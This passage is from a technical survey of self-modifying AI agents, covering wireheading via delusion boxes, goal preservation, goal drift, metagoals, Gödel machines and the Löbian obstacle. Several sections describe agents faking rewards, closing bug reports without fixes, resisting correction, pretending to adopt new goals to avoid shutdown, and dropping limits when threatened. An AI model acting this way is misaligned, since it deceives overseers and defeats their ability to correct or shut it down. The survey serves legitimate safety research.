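| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the delusion box? | Does it protect its program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Yes if nothing threatens its program; otherwise unclear | Depends on the goal |
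| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make them predictable | Yes, but the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently | Yes, so that it can keep learning |

These results are arguments, with proofs only where possible. The analysis of the reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents simplifies the question of survival by allowing only two programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing. In this setting, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its program, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it survives.

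The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. By Ring and Orseau's calculation, if it earns an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box by the time its confidence exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

Such an agent keeps its program and utility function intact but abandons the task its designers intended. The realistic chess agent could do the same. Its utility is the latest reward, so under its original utility function, tampering with the chessboard program to get a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10, while honest play has a value of 6. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule this out, because the tampering changes the input to the utility function but not the function itself.

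Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns utility by matching an on-off variable in its environment. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it falsified its observations, it would have to guess at every step and would average 0.5, so it does not falsify them. Hibbard demonstrates this in two small examples and does not prove it for agents in general. His method also requires designers to describe what the agent should look for in a model it has not yet learned.

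### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal. No rewrite can then raise its expected utility, so the theorem describes an agent that cannot improve itself. The agent might switch to faster code that makes the same choices, but it would gain nothing because the model does not penalise computing time. A real coding agent rewrites itself because its current policy is not optimal.

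"Optimal" also means optimal according to the agent's beliefs. A realistic agent that wrongly believes a rewrite will help can still make itself worse.

The agent must also know which policy or utility function each of its actions selects. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. In practice, an agent could be realistic about some changes and ignorant about others. The coding agent might understand what happens when it edits its main program but not know that a certain settings file determines which tasks its next version will pursue. It would then treat a change to that file as an ignorant agent would.

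An agent can know its successor's code without knowing what the code will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain that self-reference limits how well an agent can reason about its successors. If its method of reasoning is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but a method that is too weak prevents the agent from approving even obviously good ones.

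Finally, Everitt and colleagues assume modification independence, which means that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the next observation depend on its ordinary actions and past observations, but not on its self-modifications. The theorem is more impressive with this assumption about utility, because the agent keeps its goal even though the goal doesn't penalise self-modification. The assumption about beliefs means that the world responds the same way to two agents that behave alike, whatever programs they have adopted.

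That is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can read or alter its internals. But Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) treats the whole agent as something its environment computes and can modify.

A gate also breaks the assumption. When the coding agent proposes a rewrite, the gate checks it and returns a verdict, so the agent's next observation depends on the rewrite's content. We could instead treat the proposal as an ordinary action and let the gate install the new program, but then the environment would be modifying the agent, which the model also excludes. Either way, the theorem does not directly apply to an agent with a gate.

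### When changing goals pays

Omohundro acknowledged exceptions to his argument from the start. In his 2008 talk, he described an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by setting the stored function to zero, but he thought people were unlikely to build such an agent. He also considered an agent that is short of memory and deletes parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, which he thought would seldom happen.

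He thought a third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, was more interesting. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then reveal this to its opponent. Revenge would set back the agent's other goals, so an opponent might not believe a mere threat. An opponent who can see that the agent wants revenge has a better reason not to attack.

Each of these exceptions breaks an assumption of the theorem. The agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero has a utility that depends on its own modifications. The agent that deletes part of its function does so to save memory, but the model doesn't account for memory use. The vengeful agent's utility function changes how others respond to it, so its observations depend on that function as well as on its actions.

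Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the argument about other agents to promises and blackmail. They argue that other agents may respond to an agent's goal itself, which answers the objection that the agent could keep its goal and simply behave differently when that would serve the goal better. This matters only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

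Suppose the chess agent's owners can read its utility function and will switch it off after the current step unless it comes to value checkers equally. If it accepts the change, it will spend half its time on checkers and earn 0.3 per step from chess, for a total of $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3/(1-0.9) = 3.3$, whereas refusing gets it 0.6 from the current step and nothing afterwards. A realistic agent that understood the situation would accept, because accepting is worth more by its original goal. Omohundro's robot resisted checkers by the same reasoning, but nobody was threatening to switch it off.

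A promise to play checkers might not satisfy the owners, because they could foresee that an agent with the old goal would return to playing only chess once they could no longer switch it off. The agent would serve its original goal even better by pretending to change, if it could. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI considers pretending but decides against it because the risk of getting caught is too high.

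They also suggest that fierce competition could push many AIs towards nearly the same utility function, with little of their original goals left. This depends on how well the AIs can observe each other's goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no competitive reason to change its goals, so people could not rely on competitive pressure when they most needed it.

### What "harmless" means

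Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and evaluates the future with its current utility function. They consider the four combinations of these two design choices and show that the other three can go wrong. The "only if" therefore applies to these combinations, not to every possible way to build an agent.

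"Harmless" here means only that self-modification doesn't lower the agent's expected utility, as measured by its initial utility function and its own beliefs. Harm to people counts only if the initial utility function includes it.

Everitt and colleagues also note that, at least without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. A policy of deleting every file in a customer's repository is optimal for such a function, and a realistic agent with that function would preserve its goal.

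More ordinary mistakes in a utility function are enough to cause trouble. Suppose the coding agent's utility at each step is the share of bug reports it closes, and it finds that it can close all of them without fixing anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing this at every step is worth 10. Its engineers notice and want the utility function to count only bugs that stay fixed. Under the new function, the agent would close only the half of the reports whose bugs it had fixed, starting at the next step. Under its current function, that future is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5/(1-0.9) = 5.5$. The agent will therefore prevent the correction if it can do so by giving up less than 4.5 units of utility.

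Everitt and colleagues list such resistance as a problem with realistic agents. Their proof does not cover it, because only the agent can change itself in their model, but resistance follows from the same way of valuing the future. An agent that resists lacks corrigibility, a willingness to let its designers correct it.

A realistic agent would also object if a designer tried to avoid the problem by letting its utility function change as it learns what people want. It judges the future by its current utility function, so it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning.

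Hibbard describes an alternative from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent weights a pool of possible utility functions according to its observations. The rule for assigning the weights can stay fixed while the weights change, much as an agent can learn under a fixed policy. The agent then has a reason to keep learning, but also to protect the rule, including any mistakes in it.

Exploration raises a similar difficulty. Designers often make an agent try some actions at random so that it does not get stuck with false beliefs about the world. The agent usually expects these actions to lower its utility, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If its beliefs are wrong at that point, it may never find out.

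## Imperfect agents and drifting goals

The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals applies only to an agent that always chooses optimally, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that a nearly optimal agent nearly keeps its goals only for some kinds of error.

### Four kinds of imperfection

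They use the same model of policy modification as Everitt and colleagues and give the agent one of four flaws. For each flaw, they work out how much expected utility the agent could lose, at worst, from step $t$ onwards, discounting from that step rather than from the start.

| Flaw | Definition | Largest loss from step $t$ onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | At step 1, the agent's expected utility is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 0.10 at step 23, 10 from step 67 |
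| Imperfect values | Its score for each step is within $\epsilon$ of the correct score | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Wrong model of the world | Its probability for any event at the next step is within $\epsilon$ of the correct one | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Wrong discount factor | It uses $\gamma$ when the correct factor is a higher $\gamma^*$ | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $k=-1/\log_2\gamma$ | 87 |

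The examples use $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, with $\gamma^* = 0.99$ in the last row. An agent can get at most 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 100 with a factor of 0.99.

The formula for imperfect values contains a 2 because the agent may overrate one option by $\epsilon$ and underrate another by $\epsilon$, and so choose an option that is worse by $2\epsilon$ at every step. Random errors don't cancel out, because the agent tends to pick the options it overrates. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, random errors cause a quarter of the worst-case loss. A wrong model causes a larger loss because its errors build up within a forecast. If each step's probabilities are off by 0.01, a forecast for 50 steps ahead can be off by about 0.39.

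Only the loss from suboptimal choice depends on $t$. An agent with one of the other flaws still optimises perfectly by its own mistaken standards. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies to it, and every successor is optimal by the same standards. Its mistakes do not grow, but it has no reason to correct them.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose an agent can earn either 1 point a step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 point a step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the first option at 5.2 points and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 points and the second 93.2.

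### How a small tolerance grows

The possible loss from suboptimal choices grows over time because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, a loss of $\delta$ that starts at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates losses of up to $\epsilon$ can therefore accept a plan with $\delta$ as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the loss 22 steps later can be as large as $0.01/0.9^{22} \approx 0.102$, about ten times the tolerance. This limit rises by about 11% per step, and after 66 steps it passes 10, which is the most the agent could still get.

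Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Their example has two actions, one that earns 1 and one that earns 0, and each version of the agent installs the next. With our numbers, versions 1 to 66 take the action that earns 1, and all later versions take the other. Measured from step 1, the loss is $0.9^{66}/(1-0.9) \approx 0.0096$, just within the tolerance. From step 23 the loss is 0.097, slightly below the limit of 0.102, and from step 67 it is 10.

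The limit applies only on average. Suppose an observation follows step 1 with probability 0.001, and the agent installs a successor that would earn nothing if it occurred. This lowers expected utility by $0.001 \times 9 = 0.009$, which the agent tolerates. But if the observation occurs, the successor earns nothing from step 2 onward.

How fast the limit grows depends on the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit reaches its maximum after 8 steps if the factor is 0.5, and after 917 steps if it is 0.99. A higher factor makes the agent more patient, which slows the growth but increases the loss from a wrong model of the world. With a factor of 0.99, an agent whose model has an error of 0.01 could lose 99.5 of a possible 100.

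This arithmetic doesn't depend on self-modification, since a fixed policy could also break down at step 67. Tětek and colleagues get a better result for agents that cannot modify themselves because they assume that such an agent stays within $\epsilon$ of optimal after every history. The agent therefore still applies this standard at step 67 and avoids losing 10. A self-modifying agent may by then have replaced itself with a successor that no longer applies it.

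One possible remedy is to go back to the original agent. In any situation where it would still be within $\epsilon$ of optimal, switching back loses at most $\epsilon$ and may gain much more. Engineers could keep a copy of the original coding agent, compare it with the current version from time to time, and restore it if the current version does worse. The model does not include this kind of correction by people, and Tětek and colleagues present their result partly as an argument for more research on corrigibility.

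They do not claim that real agents will decline this fast. The decline matters if designers want the agent to work well for a long time but chose its discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation. For anyone who truly cares about the future as little as the agent does, the loss is only 0.01, so the decline doesn't matter.

### Drift without a rewrite

Researchers have measured a looser kind of drift in language models. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away over time from the goal it was instructed to pursue, and reports some drift in every agent evaluated.

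In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted and the others hardly did. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its record, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all such tests.

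These results show that a more capable successor can pick up an error from its predecessor's history, even if its own program is sound. Restoring the original coding agent might therefore not be enough if it also reads the notes its successors left. The models did not modify themselves, and the results are not evidence for or against exponential growth.

### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, assumes that an advanced AI system will be able to change its goals and asks how to limit the changes. He proposes giving it a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

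Under his simplest metagoal, the agent spends most of its time on its ordinary goals, but also tries to make each change in them smaller than the last. If $G_n$ stands for the goals after $n$ changes and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of goals, the agent aims for

$$d(G_{n+1}, G_n) < c \cdot d(G_n, G_{n-1}),$$

where $c$ is a constant below 1. Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and the first change moves the goals by 0.1. The next change is then below 0.08, the one after that below 0.064, and so on. However many changes follow, the total drift is at most $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$.

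*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers updates to the software around a language model, and limits the total change in the agent's rewards to the sum of the changes at each update. This limit stays useful over many updates only because the changes shrink. If every update could change the rewards by 0.1, the limit would reach 1 after ten updates and rule out nothing, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

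Goertzel bases his proposal on the contraction mapping theorem. Let $F$ be a function that takes each point of a space to a point of the same space. It is a contraction if there is a constant $c < 1$ such that, for all points $x$ and $y$,

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x, y).$$

If the space is complete, which roughly means it has no gaps, a contraction $F$ has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, where $F(x^*) = x^*$. Repeatedly applying $F$ converges to $x^*$ from any starting point.

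To apply the theorem to goals, we can treat self-modification as a function from the agent's current goals to its next ones. Suppose the coding agent's goal is a single number $w$, the weight it gives to speed rather than correctness, and each rewrite replaces $w$ with $0.8w + 0.1$. After a rewrite, any two weights are 0.8 times as far apart as before, so the function is a contraction. An agent that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, while one that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on, and both approach 0.5.

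This is a strange way to preserve goals, because the final goal does not depend on the one the designers chose. A function that leaves every goal unchanged preserves goals perfectly, but it is not a contraction.

The metagoal is a weaker requirement than making self-modification a contraction, because it compares only the successive goals of one agent. Two agents whose goals both shift by 0.01, then 0.008, then 0.0064 in the same direction meet the metagoal but stay exactly as far apart as they were. The weaker requirement is better for preserving goals, since each agent stays near its own starting point.

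Goertzel actually applies the theorem to a larger function, which maps the probabilities of the system's possible states in one period, including its goals, to the probabilities for the next. He argues informally that this function contracts on average because the metagoal keeps reducing differences between goals. The two-agent example undermines this argument, since the difference between the agents' goals never shrinks. He calls his treatment semi-formal and lists seven ways it could fail, such as rare extreme events or a system that gradually works around its metagoal.

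Random disturbances are another of the seven. Goertzel expects them to keep the goals fluctuating slightly around a stable state, like a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. But a damped oscillator has both friction that slows it down and a spring that pulls it back to the centre. The metagoal provides only the friction, so nothing pulls the goals back. If each disturbance moves the goals by 0.1 in a random direction, they will typically be about 1 away from where they started after 100 disturbances, and about 10 away after 10,000.

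### Moderated goal evolution

In the version described so far, changes in goals should shrink towards zero, which Goertzel calls goal stability. He also proposes a version for "moderated goal evolution", in which goals may keep changing, but only at a limited pace.

The agent estimates how far apart its goals could plausibly get within one period, and compares this with a target. The metagoal is to shrink the gap between the estimate and the target by a constant factor each period. Suppose the estimate is 0.15, the target is 0.05 and the factor is 0.8. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08 and then 0.064, so the estimate falls to 0.13, then 0.114, and eventually approaches 0.05. The pace of change settles down, but the goals can still move by 0.05 every period, so after 100 periods they could be 5 away from the original.

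Taken literally, the formula would also require an agent whose goals could not plausibly change at all to make them more changeable until they reached the target. A designer setting a limit presumably would not want this.

Goertzel suggests a more flexible method for systems with a lot of computing power. The system limits how much it changes at each step and searches for suitable rewrites, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself. He relies on Schauder's theorem, which says that a continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. Compact means roughly that a finite number of examples can approximate the whole set, and convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.

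Schauder's theorem does not imply that a system will reach a fixed point. If we repeatedly rotate a disc by 90 degrees, the centre is a fixed point, but a mark on the edge keeps circling and never reaches it. Goertzel relies on the system's own search to bring it close to a fixed point. He adds that this search would work only if the system understood itself fairly well, so the metagoal should discourage it from becoming too complex to predict itself. The system could still become too complex for people to predict.

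### Measuring and checking the drift

All these limits depend on the distance $d$, which somebody has to choose. The goals "close reports whose bugs are fixed" and "close reports" differ by a few words, so a measure based on wording would put them close together, even though an agent with the second goal might never fix a bug. A measure based on behaviour would do better, but somebody would have to decide which situations to compare.

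In the simplest version, the agent cannot change the measure. Goertzel expects a smarter system to find better ways to compare goals, so another version lets the agent revise the measure, as long as each revision is small by the current measure and the revisions shrink over time. Even one early revision could allow a large change in goals. Suppose the agent's last change moved its weight on speed by 0.1, and it then decides that differences in honesty count only a tenth as much as before. Changing its weight on honesty by 0.5 would now count as a change of 0.05, which is below the metagoal's limit of 0.08.

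Checking that self-modification is a contraction would be very hard, because the condition covers every pair of possible goals. Three rewrites that shift the goals by 0.1, 0.08 and 0.064 fit this condition, but we can't infer the size of the fourth shift from them. A gate could instead check the metagoal one rewrite at a time and reject any shift more than 0.8 times as large as the last.

But a gate that can measure distances between goals could reject any rewrite that moves the agent's goals more than 0.5 from the original. This gives the same limit as the metagoal without needing the theorem, and it still works if there are random disturbances. Engineers would have to find out what the current goals are, which is difficult for a language model because they cannot read its goals off as numbers. The gate's measurements could also miss changes that matter. For example, in a construction by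 Moser and colleagues, every accepted update raises a measured score while the true score falls.

Even a rewrite verified to be a contraction can converge to a bad goal. The coding agent above settles on a weight of 0.5 for speed, whether or not that weight is sensible. In the most extreme case, a rewrite replaces every utility function with the constant 1. This is a contraction with $c = 0$, because all goals become identical after one step, and the agent is indifferent to all outcomes from then on.

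*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent received a short statement of values, such as openness to change or conservation (a preference for proven methods), and spent 15 sessions improving a program for a programming contest. The experiment included four such statements and two controls, with ten runs for each. The average scores of the six groups spanned about 60,000 points when the statements were fixed, but about 20,000 when the agent could rewrite its statement. The lowest average, for conservation, rose from about 512,000 to 537,000, while the highest, for openness, fell from 572,000 to 557,000.

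Liang and colleagues measured scores rather than the distance between values, so the values themselves may not have converged. A preliminary reading suggests that the statements grew to several times their original length and became more specific to the task. Nobody tested whether the new statements would help with other tasks.

### Whether goals should change

Goertzel prefers controlled change to fixed goals partly because he thinks fixing goals will fail. A system that cannot edit one part of its code may adjust the other parts to get around it, or persuade someone else to make the edit. A second AI system could guard the first, but it would need good goals of its own.

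He also thinks that fixed goals are undesirable. Human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them at any one moment is unlikely to be coherent. The world changes too, and a goal that made sense at first may become impossible to achieve. He compares a good process for changing goals to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree.

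The opposing argument is that an agent allowed to change a goal because it is hard to achieve can succeed by choosing an easier one, much as the hedonistic chess agent does. Everitt and colleagues warn that intelligent systems might escape their designers' control in this way. Limiting how fast goals can change does not prevent this, because small changes can eventually add up to any goal.

Goertzel's most flexible proposal, a system that combines several metagoals, makes this problem worse. If the system had failed badly at its ordinary goals for long enough, it would favour changing them even if it could not be sure that the change would stay moderate. If neither stability nor moderate change seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could drop both restrictions. So if engineers tried to shut down a misbehaving agent, the threat to its survival could lead it to drop these restrictions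 on changing its goals.

Fixed goals also have a serious drawback, since a realistic agent resists having them corrected. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that better resist goal drift may also be harder to correct, and could pursue a deceptive plan for longer.

The case for letting goals change is therefore strong, but that doesn't mean the agent should control the change. Engineers who find a mistake in the coding agent's goal need to change it quickly and by a large amount. A metagoal that shrinks every change would prevent this if the agent also applied it to their corrections. It also wouldn't help determine which new goal is better, since it restricts only the size of a change.

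## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Limiting the size of each change does not show that any given one is an improvement. An agent could instead refuse to rewrite itself until it has a mathematical proof that the rewrite is better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such an agent, named after Kurt Gödel because his sentences about their own provability inspired the design.

### The Gödel machine

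A Gödel machine starts with a program $p$ that has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can use any existing method, such as the coding agent's current way of fixing bugs. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole program, including itself.

The proof searcher begins with a list of axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
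- the cost of each instruction and the value of each reward;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only probabilities;
- the initial contents of memory, including $p$;
- the utility function.

The list also includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and logic. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code.

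The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs a small program that writes a candidate rewrite and a proof. Each new line of the proof must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a fact the machine has just read from its own memory, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step.
2. A checking instruction looks at the last line. It looks for a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a certain time $t_1$ has higher expected utility than letting $p$ continue.
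3. If the last line is a target theorem and $t_1$ has not passed, the machine waits until $t_1$ and runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
4. Otherwise, the search goes on.

If the machine doesn't switch, $p$ continues and might find a better rewrite later. Suppose the coding agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. It has a rewrite that would earn 1.2 points per step but would delete the proof searcher, so switching now is worth 1,200 points. If the axioms imply that $p$ would find a rewrite worth 1.5 points per step after another 100 steps, then continuing is worth $100 + 900 \times 1.5 = 1{,}450$ points, and the machine should not switch. But if the first rewrite kept the searcher and still led to the second one, switching would be worth $100 \times 1.2 + 900 \times 1.5 = 1{,}470$ points, and the machine could switch.

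Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. It assumes that the axioms are consistent and allows any formally expressible utility function. Whenever the machine rewrites itself because of a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The same reasoning covers changes to the utility function, which the machine can make only if they are better according to its current one. In this respect, the machine resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

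In the theorem, "globally optimal" means optimal compared with what this particular searcher would go on to find, not with every possible program. The axioms must be true as well as consistent. If the axioms include the assumption that memory never fails, and it does fail, a valid proof can lead to a bad rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests a version for unreliable hardware in which theorems hold only with some probability.

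The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments no target theorem is provable, and that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. He replies that humans cannot do much either when there is no proof, but programmers regularly improve software by relying on tests rather than proofs.

Even when a proof exists, finding it can take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher assigns each proof-writing program $w$ a probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer programs. In phase $i$, it runs every program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. Suppose each instruction in $w$ halves its probability, and $w$ needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. If $w$ has 10 instructions, the searcher finds the proof in phase 20, after at most about two million steps. If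 $w$ has 50 instructions, it finds the proof in phase 60, which could take 73 years at a billion steps per second.

Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the fastest proof-writing program, up to a constant factor of $1/P(w)$, which is about $10^{15}$ for the program with 50 instructions. He expects the machine to reduce such delays by improving its own searcher, but it must first prove that a new searcher will make good decisions.

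### Löb's theorem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for any agent that tries to prove that a successor of its own kind can be trusted. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let $T$ be a formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. We write $T \vdash \varphi$ if $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, and arithmetic can encode them as numbers, so $T$ can also express the statement "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$", which we write as $\Box\varphi$. Anyone who trusts $T$ believes that $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Löb's theorem limits when $T$ can prove this:

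$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, a system can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true only if it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Gödel's methods guarantee that $T$ has such a sentence, with $T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$. The rest goes as follows:

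1. If $L$ is provable, then so is $\Box L \to \varphi$, because $T$ proves that the two are equivalent.
2. If $L$ is provable, then $\Box L$ is provable too, because $T$ can check a proof of $L$.
3. Combining these, $T$ proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
4. Now assume that $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Then $T$ proves $\Box L \to \varphi$.
5. But $\Box L \to \varphi$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$.
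6. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, and therefore $\varphi$.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ does not prove a contradiction. If $T$ proved this, by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own kind

Fallenstein and Soares derive the problem for an agent with three components. The first is a fallback action, which for the coding agent might be to leave the repository alone. The second is a "suggester", which nobody needs to trust, that proposes other actions and supplies proofs. The third is a verifier that checks the proofs. The agent takes a suggested action $a$ only if the verifier accepts a proof in $T$ of the statement $G(a)$, "$a$ is at least as good as the fallback". Otherwise it takes the fallback.

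If we believe that the theorems of $T$ are true, we can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback in expected utility. Now suppose the agent wants to install a successor with a better suggester but the same verifier and fallback. It needs a proof that the successor will not do worse than the fallback either, and it tries to use the same argument:

1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will take an action $a$ only if $a$ is the fallback or $\Box G(a)$ holds.
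2. The fallback is as good as itself.
3. The agent therefore only needs to prove $\Box G(a) \to G(a)$ for every possible action $a$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for an action only if it can already prove $G(a)$ for that action.
5. One possible action is to delete the repository. To complete the argument, $T$ would have to prove that deleting the repository is at least as good as leaving it alone.

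If deletion is worse and $T$ proves only true statements, no such proof exists. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor by this argument, although it has found nothing wrong with the successor. It could not even approve an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents tiling, in which an agent approves successors of its own kind and the design repeats.

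The agent cannot avoid this problem by working out exactly what a smarter successor will do and proving that each action is good, because an agent that could do this would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss this as the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, use the title phrase to mean an agent's reliable reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Most people reason this way about AlphaGo when they expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

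An agent that obeys the principle has to trust its successor's reasoning in general terms. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that an agent that models its successor's decisions naively cannot rule out a bad decision. Standard expected utility theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can work out the consequences of every policy. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, for example, correctly predicts what each of its possible successors will do.

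### The cost of too much trust

If we extend $T$ with the missing principle, so that the enlarged system has an axiom stating that whatever it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an example that needs no formal logic, which they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will run the same program at the next step and face the same choice. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later. Either way someone will press the button, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

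An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that its future self's arguments will be correct, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake. Any way around the obstacle must therefore let the agent approve good successors without letting it delay forever.

### Ten levels of trust

The simplest workaround is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with added axioms that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. Let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent using $T_1$ from trusting a successor that uses $T_0$, because the two systems are different.

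Suppose the first version of the coding agent uses $T_{10}$. It can approve a second version that uses $T_9$, which can approve a third that uses $T_8$, and so on. The eleventh version uses $T_0$ and cannot approve any successor by this method. An agent that rewrites itself once an hour reaches this point in ten hours, or in about six weeks if it starts at $T_{1000}$. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the same code also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent cannot avoid using up levels by leaving its code unchanged.

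An infinitely high starting level does not allow endless rewrites either. An agent that starts above all the finite levels can approve a successor at any of them, but it has to pick one. If it picks level one million, it has a million rewrites left. Mathematicians have defined even higher infinite levels, but every descending sequence of them comes to an end.

The later versions also become weaker at mathematics. $T_1$ proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself cannot prove if it is consistent. The eleventh version might search for proofs much faster than the original but be unable to prove statements that the original could prove easily.

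### Trust that does not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried an endless chain of systems in which $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, $T_1$ trusts $T_2$, and so on. The simple version fails because $T_0$ can prove that any proof in $T_0$ becomes a proof in $T_1$ if we raise every index by one. Since $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, it also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

They repaired the chain by having $T_n$ trust $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A computer can check this for any particular $n$. But if the base system is ordinary arithmetic, $T_0$ cannot prove that the condition holds for every $n$, because that would mean proving that set theory is consistent. It therefore cannot raise all the indices at once, and the chain stays consistent. The drawback is that $T_0$ proves that the condition fails for some $n$, and therefore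 that set theory is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians think this is false, so few people would want an agent to reason from it.

Fallenstein later found an endless chain of systems that prove only true statements. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, each system trusts the next only for claims that a computable check succeeds at every time $\ell$. Checking whether the repository still exists at time $\ell$ qualifies if the environment is computable. An agent can use the chain to justify any number of rewrites. None of the systems can prove that a button will be pressed if it never is, so such proofs cannot lead the agent to postpone pressing it forever.

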